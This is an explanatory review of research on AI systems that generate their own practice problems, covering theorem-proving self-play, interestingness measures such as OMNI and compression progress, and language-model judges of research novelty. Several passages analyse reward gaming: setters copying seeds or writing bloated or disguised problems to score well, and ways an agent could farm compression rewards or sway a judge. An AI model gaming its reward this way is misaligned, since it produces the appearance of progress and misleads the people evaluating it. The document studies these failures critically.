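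Showing the setter an unsolved target seems to have mattered more than judging the problems it wrote. Without a target or a Guide, the setter produced plenty of problems of suitable difficulty, but practicing on them helped the solver no more than training on the targets alone. The setter that saw the targets and degenerated was still more useful than an untrained one, whose problems the solver soon mastered. The collapse therefore did less harm than it seemed to, at least over 200 rounds, probably partly because the solver kept attempting the real targets and could learn from those too.

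Some of the other headline results need similar care because they compare systems that generated different numbers of outputs. The small solver eventually solved more targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters, but the larger model had only four attempts at each problem. By then, the small one had generated about 1,900 outputs per target, including those for practice problems. The full method also solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that the version without a setter never solved, but it had eight million generations, compared with four million for the other version.

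### Would the Guide have held?

A frozen judge is an obvious target for exploitation in a long training run. The Guide's average score started high and stayed high in these runs, but this proves little by itself because a setter that had learned to exploit the Guide would also score well. The problems also stayed short and the solver kept solving new targets, which is more reassuring.

Several features of the set-up probably protected the Guide from gaming. The setter's prompt already asked for a simpler, related lemma, so its problems scored well from the beginning and it had more to gain by improving their difficulty. Multiplying the two rewards also blocked some easy exploits. A copy of the target scores 0 for relevance and 3 for tidiness, but it usually gets no reward because the solver cannot prove it. Lean statements leave less room than English prose for impressive wording.

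The trial run may have mattered most. It exposed the flaws that this setter tended to develop, and the researchers blocked them before the main run. A stronger setter, or one trained for 2,000 rounds, could develop a flaw that did not appear in the trial. For example, it might write short, clean lemmas that look relevant but never help. Counting "or"s would not reveal this, and the only symptom might be slower progress on the solver's targets.

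Bailey and colleagues also doubt that a frozen Guide would be enough for the hardest problems, since a solver needs different kinds of stepping stones as it improves. They suggest training the Guide to favour problems that were soon followed by a solution to the target. This would base its training on results, but it would bring back the difficulty Eurisko had in assigning credit.

Among the last 300 targets solved in Bailey and colleagues' data, the solver trained more often on a target's practice problems as it got closer to solving the target. Bailey and colleagues interpret this as what one would expect if the practice helped. But a solver that was improving at geometry for some other reason would also start to solve the easier geometry problems shortly before the harder one. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to withhold the practice problems for some targets and see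 whether the solver took longer to solve those targets.

### An elegance filter

Dong and Ma had anticipated the drift towards artificial difficulty a year earlier. Their setter trained only on conjectures that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. They also divided the length of each conjecture's shortest proof by the length of its statement, and threw out the fifth of the conjectures with the lowest ratios. A 40-character statement with a 400-character proof has a ratio of 10, while a 400-character statement with a 200-character proof has a ratio of 0.5 and would probably be thrown out.

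This is quite a good rough measure of elegance, because mathematicians admire short statements with deep proofs. However, the cut-off is relative, so if all the conjectures in a batch become bloated, the filter still keeps four-fifths of them. A bloated conjecture can also pass the filter if its proof is tedious and as long-winded as its statement.

The model trained by self-play with the filter proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result. When Bailey and colleagues ran Dong and Ma's code on their own 3,323 targets, the version with the Guide overtook it after about a million generations. The two methods also differ in several other ways, including how the solver trains, so the comparison doesn't show that the Guide is better than the filter.

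Dong and Ma also noted that if the reward for a conjecture depends on that conjecture alone, the setter does best by finding the highest-scoring one and repeating it, whatever the scoring rule. They therefore weighted the selected conjectures so that their overall mix of topics resembled that of the unproved theorems. This may have only partly solved the problem, since *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the conjectures still tended to concentrate on specific topics even when the starting theorems were diverse.

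### Rewarding what moves the solver

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward usefulness more directly. Two problems with the same solve rate can teach different things, so the method asks whether training on a problem would push the solver in a helpful direction. For any solved problem, software can calculate a gradient, a long list of numbers that describes how to adjust the solver's parameters to make that solution more likely. The setter's reward compares this with the gradient for some reference problems:

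reward = cosine(gradient of new problem, gradient of reference problems)

The cosine works as it does for embeddings, and it is negative if the two adjustments point in opposing directions. When it is positive, a small enough training step on the new problem should also improve the solver's performance on the reference. The cosine thus approximates learning progress without the need to train a copy of the solver.

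In a coding experiment, the reference was 32 mathematics problems that the setter never saw. Compared with a reward for difficulty, the new reward raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics tests, though the mathematics gain is less certain because results varied considerably between the three training runs. The new method also takes longer per step. When each method had 69 hours of processor time, its lead fell to about 1.0 point in coding and about 0.7 in mathematics.

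The theorem-proving experiment used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 targets, but the setter started from a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and the seed's proof also served as the reference. The setter could therefore best match the seed's gradient by writing the seed again. By round 75, 96% of the eligible problems were close copies. At round 39, 77.5% had been identical to their seeds apart from changed names. Under the difficulty reward, copying fell below 1% by round 40.

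Bailey and colleagues' setter had less opportunity for this trick because its starting theorems were unsolved, so copies would seldom have earned anything. *CompassPlay* adds a penalty for copying:

reward = cosine × (1 − overlap)

where overlap is the number of symbols and words the two statements share, divided by the number of different ones they contain between them. An exact copy with a cosine of 1 now earns nothing, while a new problem with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.5 earns 0.2. Renaming the variables reduces the measured overlap, so a setter could in principle get around the penalty with a disguised copy. At round 40, only about 1% of the problems were copies of that kind.

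The corrected reward matched the difficulty reward's 150-round total in 93 rounds, using 40% less processor time. By round 150, it had led to 2,031 solved targets, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. Each method had only one run, so this final difference could easily be chance. The uncorrected version averaged about three more solved targets than the difficulty reward over much of the training, even though most of its problems were copies. As in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, very poor problems did little measurable harm to a solver that was also working on the real ones.

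*GASP*, another method for coding problems, is also based on the premise that hard problems are not necessarily interesting or informative. It guides the setter with real questions that are difficult for the model. All these remedies depend on people to supply worthwhile targets, whether unsolved theorems, reference problems or goalpost questions. They can help a laboratory find stepping stones to a theorem it has already chosen, but they are much less helpful for choosing the theorem.

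### When proving more theorems is not enough

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) analyses what a setter and solver could achieve in principle. It treats all theorems as points in a network, linking two theorems if any solver of the kind under study would prove them about equally often. The setter starts from a theorem that the solver has learned and moves at random to a neighbour. If the solver can prove the neighbour reasonably often, that theorem joins the training set, and the process repeats.

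Chen and Li proved that the number of theorems within the solver's reach can grow exponentially. The main condition is that every finite group of theorems has enough links leading out of it. A constant κ measures this, and in the simplest version at least 1/κ of the link-ends in any group must belong to links that leave it. If ε is the share of training theorems on which the solver may fall short, the guaranteed minimum grows each round by a factor of

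[(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]²

With κ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the factor is about 1.18, so the minimum doubles roughly every four rounds. If ε is above 0.125, the factor falls below 1 and the proof no longer guarantees growth. The proof also assumes that the setter can list a theorem's neighbours and that the solver generalises well to theorems like those it trained on.

The number of provable theorems is a poor measure of mathematical knowledge, though. Anyone who can prove A can also prove "A or B" for any B. Chen and Li make a similar point about ever more complicated arithmetic problems, which could increase the total endlessly without requiring a new idea. The number of provable theorems could therefore grow exponentially even during the kind of collapse that Bailey and colleagues observed.

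Chen and Li instead propose counting the theorems that lie within a few steps of something the solver can prove. Suppose 20 theorems form a line, each linked to the next, and two solvers can each prove six of them. The first can prove numbers 5 to 10, so eight theorems, numbers 4 to 11, are within one step. The second can prove numbers 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17, so 18 theorems are within one step. Chen and Li's improved setter favours neighbouring theorems from which further random steps would lead to different parts of the network.

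This would discourage a setter from filling in one small region, which makes it a more careful version of the distance rewards for behaviour and text. Whether it would discourage needless complexity depends on the shape of the network. If tangled statements lie close to the simple theorems they are built from, a setter gains little by adding more of them. If they form a large region of their own, a setter could score well for diversity by spreading out through it. The links record only which theorems are about equally hard for the solvers, not which ones a mathematician would want to prove.

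## Asking a language model what is interesting

Neither self-play rewards nor distance rewards depend on whether anyone would care about the answer. In OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), Zhang and colleagues proposed that designers ask a language model what people would find interesting instead of trying to write a formula for it.

### The case against formulas

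Their field is open-ended learning, in which an agent keeps acquiring new skills instead of mastering one task. Such an agent has infinitely many tasks to choose from. Learning progress rules out tasks that are too hard or already mastered, but it leaves countless tasks that the agent could learn and nobody would value. For example, a robot that can kick a ball into a goal can always practise kicking it slightly further to the left.

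Designers had tried to exclude such tasks by defining novelty or interest, but optimising against those definitions repeatedly produced pathologies. Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model already has a usable sense of what is interesting, because it has trained on vast amounts of text in which people write about what interests or bores them.

The failures of formulas are good evidence that formulas can be exploited, but not that a learned model of taste is safer, because the model is still a proxy. Nobody can write the model's standard as a short formula, which may make its faults harder to predict, both for the designer and for a system that exploits them.

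### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI gives each task a weight that determines how often the agent practises it. The weight starts from learning progress, measured by how much the agent's success rate at the task has changed. OMNI then tells the language model which tasks the agent already does well, and the model sorts the others into interesting and dull. OMNI multiplies the weight of every dull task by 0.001.

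Suppose an agent is making equal progress on 100 tasks, of which 10 are distinct and 90 are minor variations. If it chose tasks by learning progress alone, it would spend 90% of its practice on the variations. With the filter, the variations have a combined weight of 0.09 against 10 for the distinct tasks, so they get about 0.9% of the practice. But if the model wrongly classifies one of the 10 distinct tasks as dull, the agent will practise that task about once in 9,000 attempts until the model reclassifies it.

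Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three environments: Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft; BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid world; and AI2-THOR, which simulates the rooms of a house. OMNI outperformed choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. They also compared the language model with an oracle, a filter given the right answers. This comparison helps find the model's mistakes, but the researchers must first decide which tasks are interesting. The experiments therefore show that a language model can recognise dull tasks of a kind the researchers had in mind.

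These results show much less about the effects of heavy optimisation. OMNI trains the agent to complete tasks and gives it no reward when the model calls a task interesting. Zhang and colleagues recognise that Goodhart's law could also apply to a model of interest, and they suggest human feedback as a remedy. However, people could correct only the faults they notice in the model.

### A system that writes its own tasks

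In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model invents tasks for a simulated R2D2 robot that can move, turn and jump. The model is given a few similar tasks from an archive of successes and failures, and describes a new one that should be both learnable and interesting. A language model then writes the code for the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. Before any training, a language model is prompted again to compare the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive, and the task is discarded if it adds nothing interesting. Faldor and colleagues liken this process to a researcher starting from a handful of papers and checking the wider literature afterwards.

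In one run that actually trained a robot, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the filter rejected one. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks, and after it failed an obstacle course, the system put fewer obstacles in the next one. A longer run of 200 rounds assumed that the robot could learn every task. It started with three simple tasks without moving objects and went on to tasks that involved lifts, levers and retrieving objects from other rooms.

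Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with two other versions, one without the archive and one without the model of interest. They measured diversity by placing each task's text embedding on a two-dimensional grid and counting the occupied cells. The full system filled significantly more cells (p < 0.05), but they ran each method only three times, and an exact version of their statistical test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with so few runs. Their diversity measure also has the weaknesses of any measure based on distance between texts.

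Their other measure counts tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually solves, and that a language model rates as interesting given the earlier tasks. The full system scored significantly higher on this measure, with five runs per method. This is a rather circular test of a model of interestingness, because a language model also does the scoring. Code written by a language model determined whether the robot had solved a task, and when 50 people checked its results, they agreed with 72.7% of them.

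A generator could in principle learn to persuade the judge that reads its text, but Faldor and colleagues did not train the generator on the judge's verdicts. Selection was also very weak. If the filter rejects the worst-scoring task of 23, the remaining 22 have an average score only about 0.09 standard deviations above that of the whole batch, assuming normally distributed scores. The best of 100 would be 2.5 standard deviations above average. Gaming could still arise indirectly, because accepted tasks enter the archive and serve as examples for later ones, so a style that the judge overrates could spread. The published runs show no sign of this, but it probably would not be visible after a few hundred rounds of such weak selection.

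Faldor and colleagues searched online and did not find the same environments, but they cannot rule out that the tasks resemble ones in the language model's training data. They think the model's judgments of what is interesting might extend well beyond human examples once it has a growing archive to refer to, and they leave this for others to test.

In newer systems, models answer similar questions about research itself. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to review a mathematical conjecture and grade its interest from 1 to 3, where 1 means that few people would care. The prompt bases the decision to pursue, revise or drop the conjecture on the model's specific objections, not on this grade. This should reduce the advantage a conjecture gets from merely sounding important.

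### Interest as progress still to come

In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) instead try to define interest without reference to people. They accept that OMNI works in practice, but doubt that the things a person would want to learn next are the ones that would teach a machine the most. A language model also has no special access to what it could still learn.

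Their definition uses compression. A million digits of π take about 3.3 million bits to list, while a program of a few thousand bits can compute them if it has enough time. Write Kʳ(x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x within r steps, and K(x) for the shortest with no time limit. Let B be the system's compressed record of its past and o a new object. After r steps of effort,

interest = Kʳ(Bo) − expected value of K(Bo)

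where Bo is the record followed by the object. Interest is thus the number of bits that the system can still expect to save. Random static offers nothing to save, and neither does a pattern the system has fully learned. An object can also be interesting because it makes the old record shorter, as when a new theory explains old measurements.

Learning progress measures what an agent has already gained. Herrmann and Schmidhuber want to know what it will gain, before it spends the effort. No one can compute K in general, so they ask whether past savings predict future ones. They imagine a search through models of increasing complexity, which has reached complexity t and made its last breakthrough at complexity m. Apart from logarithmic corrections,

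chance of another breakthrough ≈ 2^−(t − m)

Every extra bit of stagnation halves the chance. The size and number of the earlier breakthroughs hardly matter, although practical methods often rely on the size of the latest one.

The result depends on a prior, an assumption about which objects the world tends to contain. One prior favours short strings, and another favours strings that short programs can produce. If the best description so far is 100 bits longer than the complexity the search has reached, another breakthrough is about 99 times as likely under the second prior as under the first, and the expected saving is about 2,475 times as large. Under a third prior, which penalises long computations, the chance of further progress is about zero.

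The proofs concern running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems. The largest case had about 2.3 billion programs, and each program ran for up to 100,000 steps. They found outputs that several programs could produce, and checked how much shorter the slower programs were. The longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement remained on average. This supports the rule for the outputs of tiny programs, but not necessarily for research problems. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the whole history of progress to matter in more structured subjects.

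The answer to a problem can become more valuable as expected progress per hour falls. Someone following the rule would have abandoned Fermat's Last Theorem centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it. That could have been sensible, but mathematicians value the proof partly because the problem had gone unsolved for so long.

None of these experiments trained an agent to earn compression progress, so they don't show how one would game it. Two ways are easy to construct. If the reward counts only gains, an agent can repeatedly forget and relearn a 100-bit regularity, earning 100 bits each time. Subtracting losses makes the cycle worth nothing. An agent that creates its own data can also scramble a text with a short key, discard the key and search for it. Each key it finds saves many bits but teaches it only about its own puzzle. Measuring progress on data that the agent can neither write nor see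 would prevent this. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) names both precautions in its title.

### Measures of an interesting theorem

Mathematics is a good place to test such measures, because textbooks and libraries record what mathematicians thought worth keeping. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) built an environment in which a program starts from a few definitions and forms new concepts and conjectures, much as AM did. A short piece of code rates how interesting each item is, which guides the program's next step. They had a language model write and revise many versions of this code, and kept those that led the program to rediscover the most items from a list of 180 concepts and statements in a number theory textbook.

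| Measure of interest | Average rediscoveries in a 60-second run, starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.4 |
| Novelty | 5.1 |
| Few construction steps | 8.6 |
| Code written by GPT-4o without revision, average | 6.5 |
| The same, best of 64 | 9.5 |
| Evolved code, simpler method | 22.4 |
| Evolved code, reusing successful routines | 24.0 |

Novelty was barely better than chance. GPT-4o's unrevised code tended to reward long constructions and well-connected items, so irrelevant early concepts scored highly and the program moved further and further from the textbook. A language model trained on a great deal of mathematics evidently can't be relied on to write down what makes mathematics interesting, which fits Zhang and colleagues' distrust of formulas.

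The evolved measures overrated the concept of equality, which is essential at the start, and the program went on to produce redundant or empty statements about it. They had been selected because they helped with the early items on the textbook list. Their scores may also be somewhat inflated, because the same list was used both to select the code and to evaluate it. The list also rewards only rediscovery, so a concept that was both new and important would have scored zero.

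Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared measures with mathematicians' choices in Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics that contains 237,115 theorems written by hand. Gangloff recorded which theorems the contributors had marked as main results, which appeared on curated lists, and which had names. Gangloff then trained a statistical model to predict these choices from features such as the length of the statement and proof, the depth of the chain of earlier results, and the number of subfields the proof drew on.

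The scores below give the probability that a measure ranks a chosen theorem above one that was not chosen, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Language model shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Combined features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Features and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

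The first row is close to the elegance filter that Dong and Ma used in self-play. It has predictive value, but there are counterexamples. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines, and a routine calculation can need a long proof for a short statement. The combined features did about as well as a language model that was also given the proof, except on the curated lists, where the language model did better. Gangloff attributes this to the model's knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey.

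Another of Gangloff's tests is more relevant to an idea generator. A language model wrote dull variations of 1,467 chosen theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions, and Gangloff tested which measure could pick out the original. The groups typically had six candidates, and the language-model judge ranked the original first 34% of the time. The features did so 33% of the time, after Gangloff removed those that revealed the answer through the surrounding text. Guessing would have been correct 21% of the time.

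A stricter version tested the model on a type of variation it had not trained on. When that type was special cases, the model ranked the original higher in only 16% of pairs. A generator trained to maximize this score could restrict a known theorem to a special case and usually score higher than the theorem itself. A reward therefore has a much harder task than separating major theorems from minor lemmas, because a system in training can produce any number of near-copies.

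### Can a measure of interest be neutral?

The formal measures appeal partly because they seem to let an agent choose its problems without adopting anyone's values. Herrmann and Schmidhuber hold that a truly open-ended system cannot depend on people to filter its data or design its curriculum, and must find promising subjects that human intuition has not explored. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) consider whether a formula could provide "universal objective measures" of a theorem's importance.

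Critics of neutrality can point to how researchers identify failures. Agents that watch static, novelty searches that produce trivial variants and setters that write convoluted theorems all do exactly what they are rewarded for. Researchers who call these results worthless are therefore using a standard that the reward does not contain.

This objection rules out prediction error but applies only partly to compression progress. Static yields no compression savings and a trivial variant yields very few, so compression progress ranks both low. Whether anything can be learned from static is a question of fact, not taste. The choice of prior does not decide the answer either, because a prior is a belief about what the world contains, and evidence can count against it.

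Counting every saved bit as equally good is a value judgement. Suppose a system studies a hospital's archive and finds two things: a numbering pattern in a million scanned forms, which saves one bit per form, and a drug combination that explains heart failure in 300 patients, which saves ten bits per patient. The numbering pattern saves a million bits in total and the drug combination saves 3,000, but almost anyone would rather know about the drug combination. A defender could reply that the system's purpose is to compress the archive, but someone chose that purpose and which archive to give the system.

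A model of human interest does not avoid the problem, because its judgements have to come from particular people. OMNI's come from whoever wrote the training text, and may not match those people's judgements accurately. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models and people choose different goals. Mishra and colleagues (2025), whom Gangloff cites, found that language models do not reliably match people's judgements of which mathematical problems are interesting.

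Gangloff's results suggest that human taste is less arbitrary than this might imply, at least in mathematics. A single set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for the three kinds of choice in Mathlib, and taste did not seem to differ between subfields. It did differ between individual authors, but the differences were small and stable. The same weights also predicted some of the choices in two other libraries. They failed on elementary laws such as the commutative law, which mathematicians name and use constantly, and in one library ranked such results below ordinary ones.

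Gangloff avoids calling this agreement objective, since the data come only from people doing mathematics today, most of whom have had a similar education. The labels record what one community finds interesting, including its habits and blind spots. The data hardly represent applied mathematicians, or the scientists who use mathematics, and they might well prefer other theorems. The program built by Tsoukalas and colleagues chose its own steps, but the 180 items that decided its score came from a book of problems used to train the American mathematical olympiad team, so Gangloff is not quite right to describe their measure as learned independently of what people select.

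Cases of gaming cannot settle this dispute, because they show a gap between a measure and an aim but don't show what the aim should be. An engineer testing a random number generator might want an agent that never looks away from static, although only the aim would have changed and the agent's behaviour and score would be the same as before.

The same limit applies to repairs. Even a perfect Guide would not have shown whether Bailey and colleagues chose the right target theorems.

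## Language models as judges of novel research ideas

Gangloff could test measures of interest against Mathlib, which records what mathematicians chose to keep. Most new research ideas have no such record, so automated research systems often ask a language model whether an idea is novel. Researchers have tested these judges on ideas that didn't come from a generator trained to score well with them. Even in these fairly easy tests, the judges often disagreed with experts, and some changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the question.

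### Scoring one idea or comparing two

A typical system has a model write many ideas, discards those that a judge rates as unoriginal, and runs experiments on the rest. The AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, runs experiments and drafts papers, can use an agent that searches the literature repeatedly until it decides whether an idea is novel. Developers also use judges to show that one idea generator is better than another. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues point out in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) that most developers write their own judge for this and seldom test its instructions.

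A pointwise judge rates one idea at a time, with a score or just a yes or no. A pairwise judge compares two ideas and picks the more novel one. Scoring 100 ideas takes only 100 calls to the model, but a filter that uses the scores needs a cut-off. If the judge gives nearly every idea 7 out of 10, a cut-off of 6 removes almost nothing and a cut-off of 8 removes almost everything.

Pairwise comparisons need no cut-off, but 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs. Judges can favour whichever idea comes first, so evaluators often show them each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. A knockout tournament needs fewer calls, but one wrong judgment can eliminate the best idea. The best of 128 ideas has to win seven rounds, so if the judge picks the better idea 80% of the time, the best one wins the tournament only about 21% of the time.

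### Checking the judge against later papers

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, compared a judge's marks with what researchers went on to publish. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model, wrote 100 ideas with the help of papers from before June 2023, and another 100 given only the name of a topic in AI. Jiang then looked for similar work among 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea matched a paper if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Each paper had an impact score:

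impact = 0.6 × citations (rescaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference

An idea received the score of its highest-impact match, or zero if it matched nothing. Another model, Qwen3-32B, separately rated every idea three times on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Average result | Ideas written with earlier papers | Ideas written from a topic name |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark | 7.44 | 7.40 |
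| Judge's mark for novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Judge's mark for expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| Judge's mark for feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |
| Share matching a later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Later-impact score | 0.297 | 0.119 |

The judge gave both groups almost the same overall marks, although the ideas written with earlier papers scored 2.5 times as high on later impact. It gave the other group higher marks for novelty and expected impact.

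One idea that Jiang calls "overhyped" was a game-theoretic framework for alignment in multi-agent systems. The judge gave it 8.0, but it matched no later paper, and Jiang considers it too broad to publish. One "hidden gem" was to improve an image generator by arranging it in stages and using knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The judge gave it only 7.33, apparently because it seemed incremental, but it matched a later paper with 53 citations.

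Such mismatches would occur even if the judge were guessing. Of the 100 ideas written with earlier papers, 43 had above-median marks from the judge and 40 had above-median impact scores. If marks and impact were unrelated, about 17 ideas would be above the median on both, and 17 were. The overall mark was therefore almost useless as a guide to later impact, though not reliably wrong.

The marks for novelty look worse. Among the ideas written with earlier papers, these marks correlated negatively with later impact (−0.29, p = 0.003). For the other group the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be chance. With 100 ideas in each group, the difference between the two correlations could also be chance, so it doesn't show that the judge treated the groups differently. Jiang used only one judge, and another might have done better.

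The impact score may account for part of the negative correlation, because it rewards conformity. An idea that departs from what everyone is working on will probably match nothing and score zero, however good it is. Even a perfect judge of novelty could therefore give ratings that correlate negatively with this score. Jiang acknowledges the bias and accepts it in order to measure real research trends.

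Ideas on crowded topics also have an advantage. Ideas written with earlier papers matched nine later papers on average, compared with about three for the other group. About 8% of the papers in the collection appeared at leading conferences, and matching one of these is worth at least 0.4. Nine papers drawn at random would include at least one about 53% of the time, compared with about 22% for three papers. The ratio of impact scores also depends on the similarity cut-off, falling to 1.1 with a cut-off of 0.93 and rising to 3.8 with 0.965.

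Another problem is that Llama's training data ran until December 2023, six months into the period that Jiang treats as the future. One of the successful ideas matched IP-Adapter, a much-cited paper from August 2023 that the model could have seen. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the gap between them, but it makes the matches with later papers less impressive.

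### Experts and judges on the same questions

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) directly compared language-model judges with experts on research questions, which are easier to assess than full proposals with methods and experiments. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 human research questions, which language models reconstructed from 746 well-cited computer science papers. Six models read the earlier work behind each human question and wrote five questions of their own.

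Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored each question from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap in the literature. For 50 cases, two experts also compared the human question with the best of five from GPT-5.5 on non-obviousness alone, without knowing which was which.

| Who compared the 50 pairs | Preferred the human question | Preferred the generated question | Tie |
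|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The best-of-five rule favours the models. If six equally good questions competed without ties, one of the five generated questions would win 83% of the time, so Gemini's 82% doesn't by itself show a bias towards generated questions. The disagreement with the experts is better evidence of bias. The experts preferred the human question to GPT-5.5's, even though the rule should have helped GPT-5.5 with them too, unless the scores used to pick its best question were worse than a random choice.

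Gemini agreed with Expert 1 on only 22% of the pairs, while the two experts agreed with each other on 60%. Most of this difference arises because Gemini and the experts had opposite general preferences. Given how often each chose the human question, the generated question or a tie, Gemini and Expert 1 would agree on about 19% of pairs by chance, and the two experts on about 49%. Gemini's choices therefore gave little help in predicting which pairs would go against an expert's usual preference.

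The judges also favoured the models more when they saw the questions together. Across the benchmark, when they marked each question alone, both judges marked GPT-5.5's best question above the human one for non-obviousness in 27% of cases. This rose to 49% when they marked all six questions together.

The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Embedding similarity did not reflect this. Among questions with a single background paper, the human questions were on average more similar to that paper than GPT-5.5's questions were, at 0.61 versus 0.59 with one embedding model and 0.54 versus 0.46 with another.

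Sinhahajari and colleagues then asked the judges how closely each question was tied to one paper, dataset or metric. Gemini rated the human question as less closely tied in 82% of the same 50 pairs, and DeepSeek did so in 90%. The judges could evidently detect narrowness when asked about it, but they had still preferred the generated questions.

The evidence that narrowness explains the experts' choices is less clear. The judges' verdicts on narrowness matched Expert 1's verdicts on non-obviousness in 72% and 76% of pairs, which Sinhahajari and colleagues regard as strong agreement. But the judges and Expert 1 both usually favoured the human question, which alone would produce agreement of about 66% and 71%. The judges' agreement with Expert 2 was no better than chance.

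Sinhahajari and colleagues also prompted Gemini to write broader questions. Gemini rated the best of these as no more closely tied to one source than the human questions. It also rated them as less original than its earlier questions, with the average falling from 2.39 to 1.90. The experts still preferred the human question in 62% and 56% of 50 new pairs. Comparing the questions side by side, both judges still found the human one broader in most of those pairs, so the new prompt had not entirely removed the narrowness.

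Judges may also favour text that AI helped to write. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, collected 70 one-page proposals from student teams, some of which had worked with AI. GPT-4.1 came closer to the human reviewers' scores than the other models tested, but it often ranked proposals differently from the reviewers. It gave higher scores to the AI-assisted proposals, while the reviewers saw essentially no difference. But teams with and without AI worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so differences in topic may explain the higher scores.

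### The same pair under different prompts

Sternlicht and colleagues tested how much a judge's verdict depends on its instructions. They chose 154 highly rated abstracts that reviewers had clearly praised for originality, all submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They paired each with either a low-rated abstract whose originality reviewers had disputed or an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written given only the name of a research area. A good judge should pick the praised abstract in every pair.

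Six GPT and Claude models each judged every pair six times, three times in each order, and an even split counted as a tie. The table shows rounded results for two of these models on the pairs that contained a generated idea.

| What the prompt asked | GPT-5.4: right / tied / wrong | Claude Opus 4.6: right / tied / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more novel, by detailed criteria? | 78% / 5% / 17% | 86% / 3% / 10% |
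| Reviewers found one novel and the other not. Which was novel? | 94% / 3% / 4% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| Reviewers found one more novel. Which one? | 60% / 6% / 34% | 79% / 16% / 5% |
| Which is novel? | 41% / 10% / 49% | 73% / 27% / 1% |

When the prompt left out the reviewers' verdict and asked only which idea was novel, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 points, and it changed its answer on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one of its two answers on each of those pairs must be wrong, whether or not the praised abstracts really were more novel.

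The problem did not show up on pairs of human abstracts, where the same change of prompt moved GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points, compared with 21 for Opus 4.6. A developer who tested both judges on published papers would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to the prompt.

Mentioning reviewers might lead a judge to look for the idea that resembles a real conference submission, which would work well here regardless of either idea's merit. To remove differences in style, Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. The swings grew, and GPT-5.4 was right on only 22% of the pairs when asked which idea was novel. Style therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, although a plan can still reveal how specific an idea is.

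GPT-5.4 was just as inconsistent between the two formats. Its published scores imply that it rejected all 154 generated ideas and 84 of the 154 praised ones when it judged ideas one at a time by detailed criteria. But when asked only which idea in a pair was novel, it preferred the generated one in about half of the pairs.

### Retrieval, reasoning and the strongest judge

Developers often try to improve judges by giving them related papers or more time to reason. In these tests, providing five relevant abstracts raised some judges' accuracy by at most 16 points and lowered that of others. Reducing the reasoning effort lowered accuracy by at most 7 points, and some judges became more accurate.

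Related papers can make a judge too harsh or too lenient. Without them, GPT-5.4 recognised one praised idea as a new synthesis of known ingredients. Given separate papers on the ingredients, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination. In another case, it at first correctly rejected a generated idea to link taste and smell with images and language, but then accepted it because none of the five papers covered the whole combination. The prompt had asked it to judge novelty relative to the papers provided, which probably encouraged this mistake.

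GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, scored 11 points below Opus 4.6 and cost ten times as much, even though it could search the literature without limit and Opus 4.6 had only the usual five abstracts. Two systems built to check novelty, including the AI Scientist's, also did worse than the cheapest prompted judge using the same underlying model.

Opus 4.6's results are the best evidence in favour of language models as judges. It was right on all 154 pairs under one prompt. Under another, its accuracy fell to 73%, but nearly all of the drop came from ties, and it preferred the generated idea only once. When it judged ideas one at a time, it accepted 124 of the praised abstracts and only four of the generated ideas, according to its published scores.

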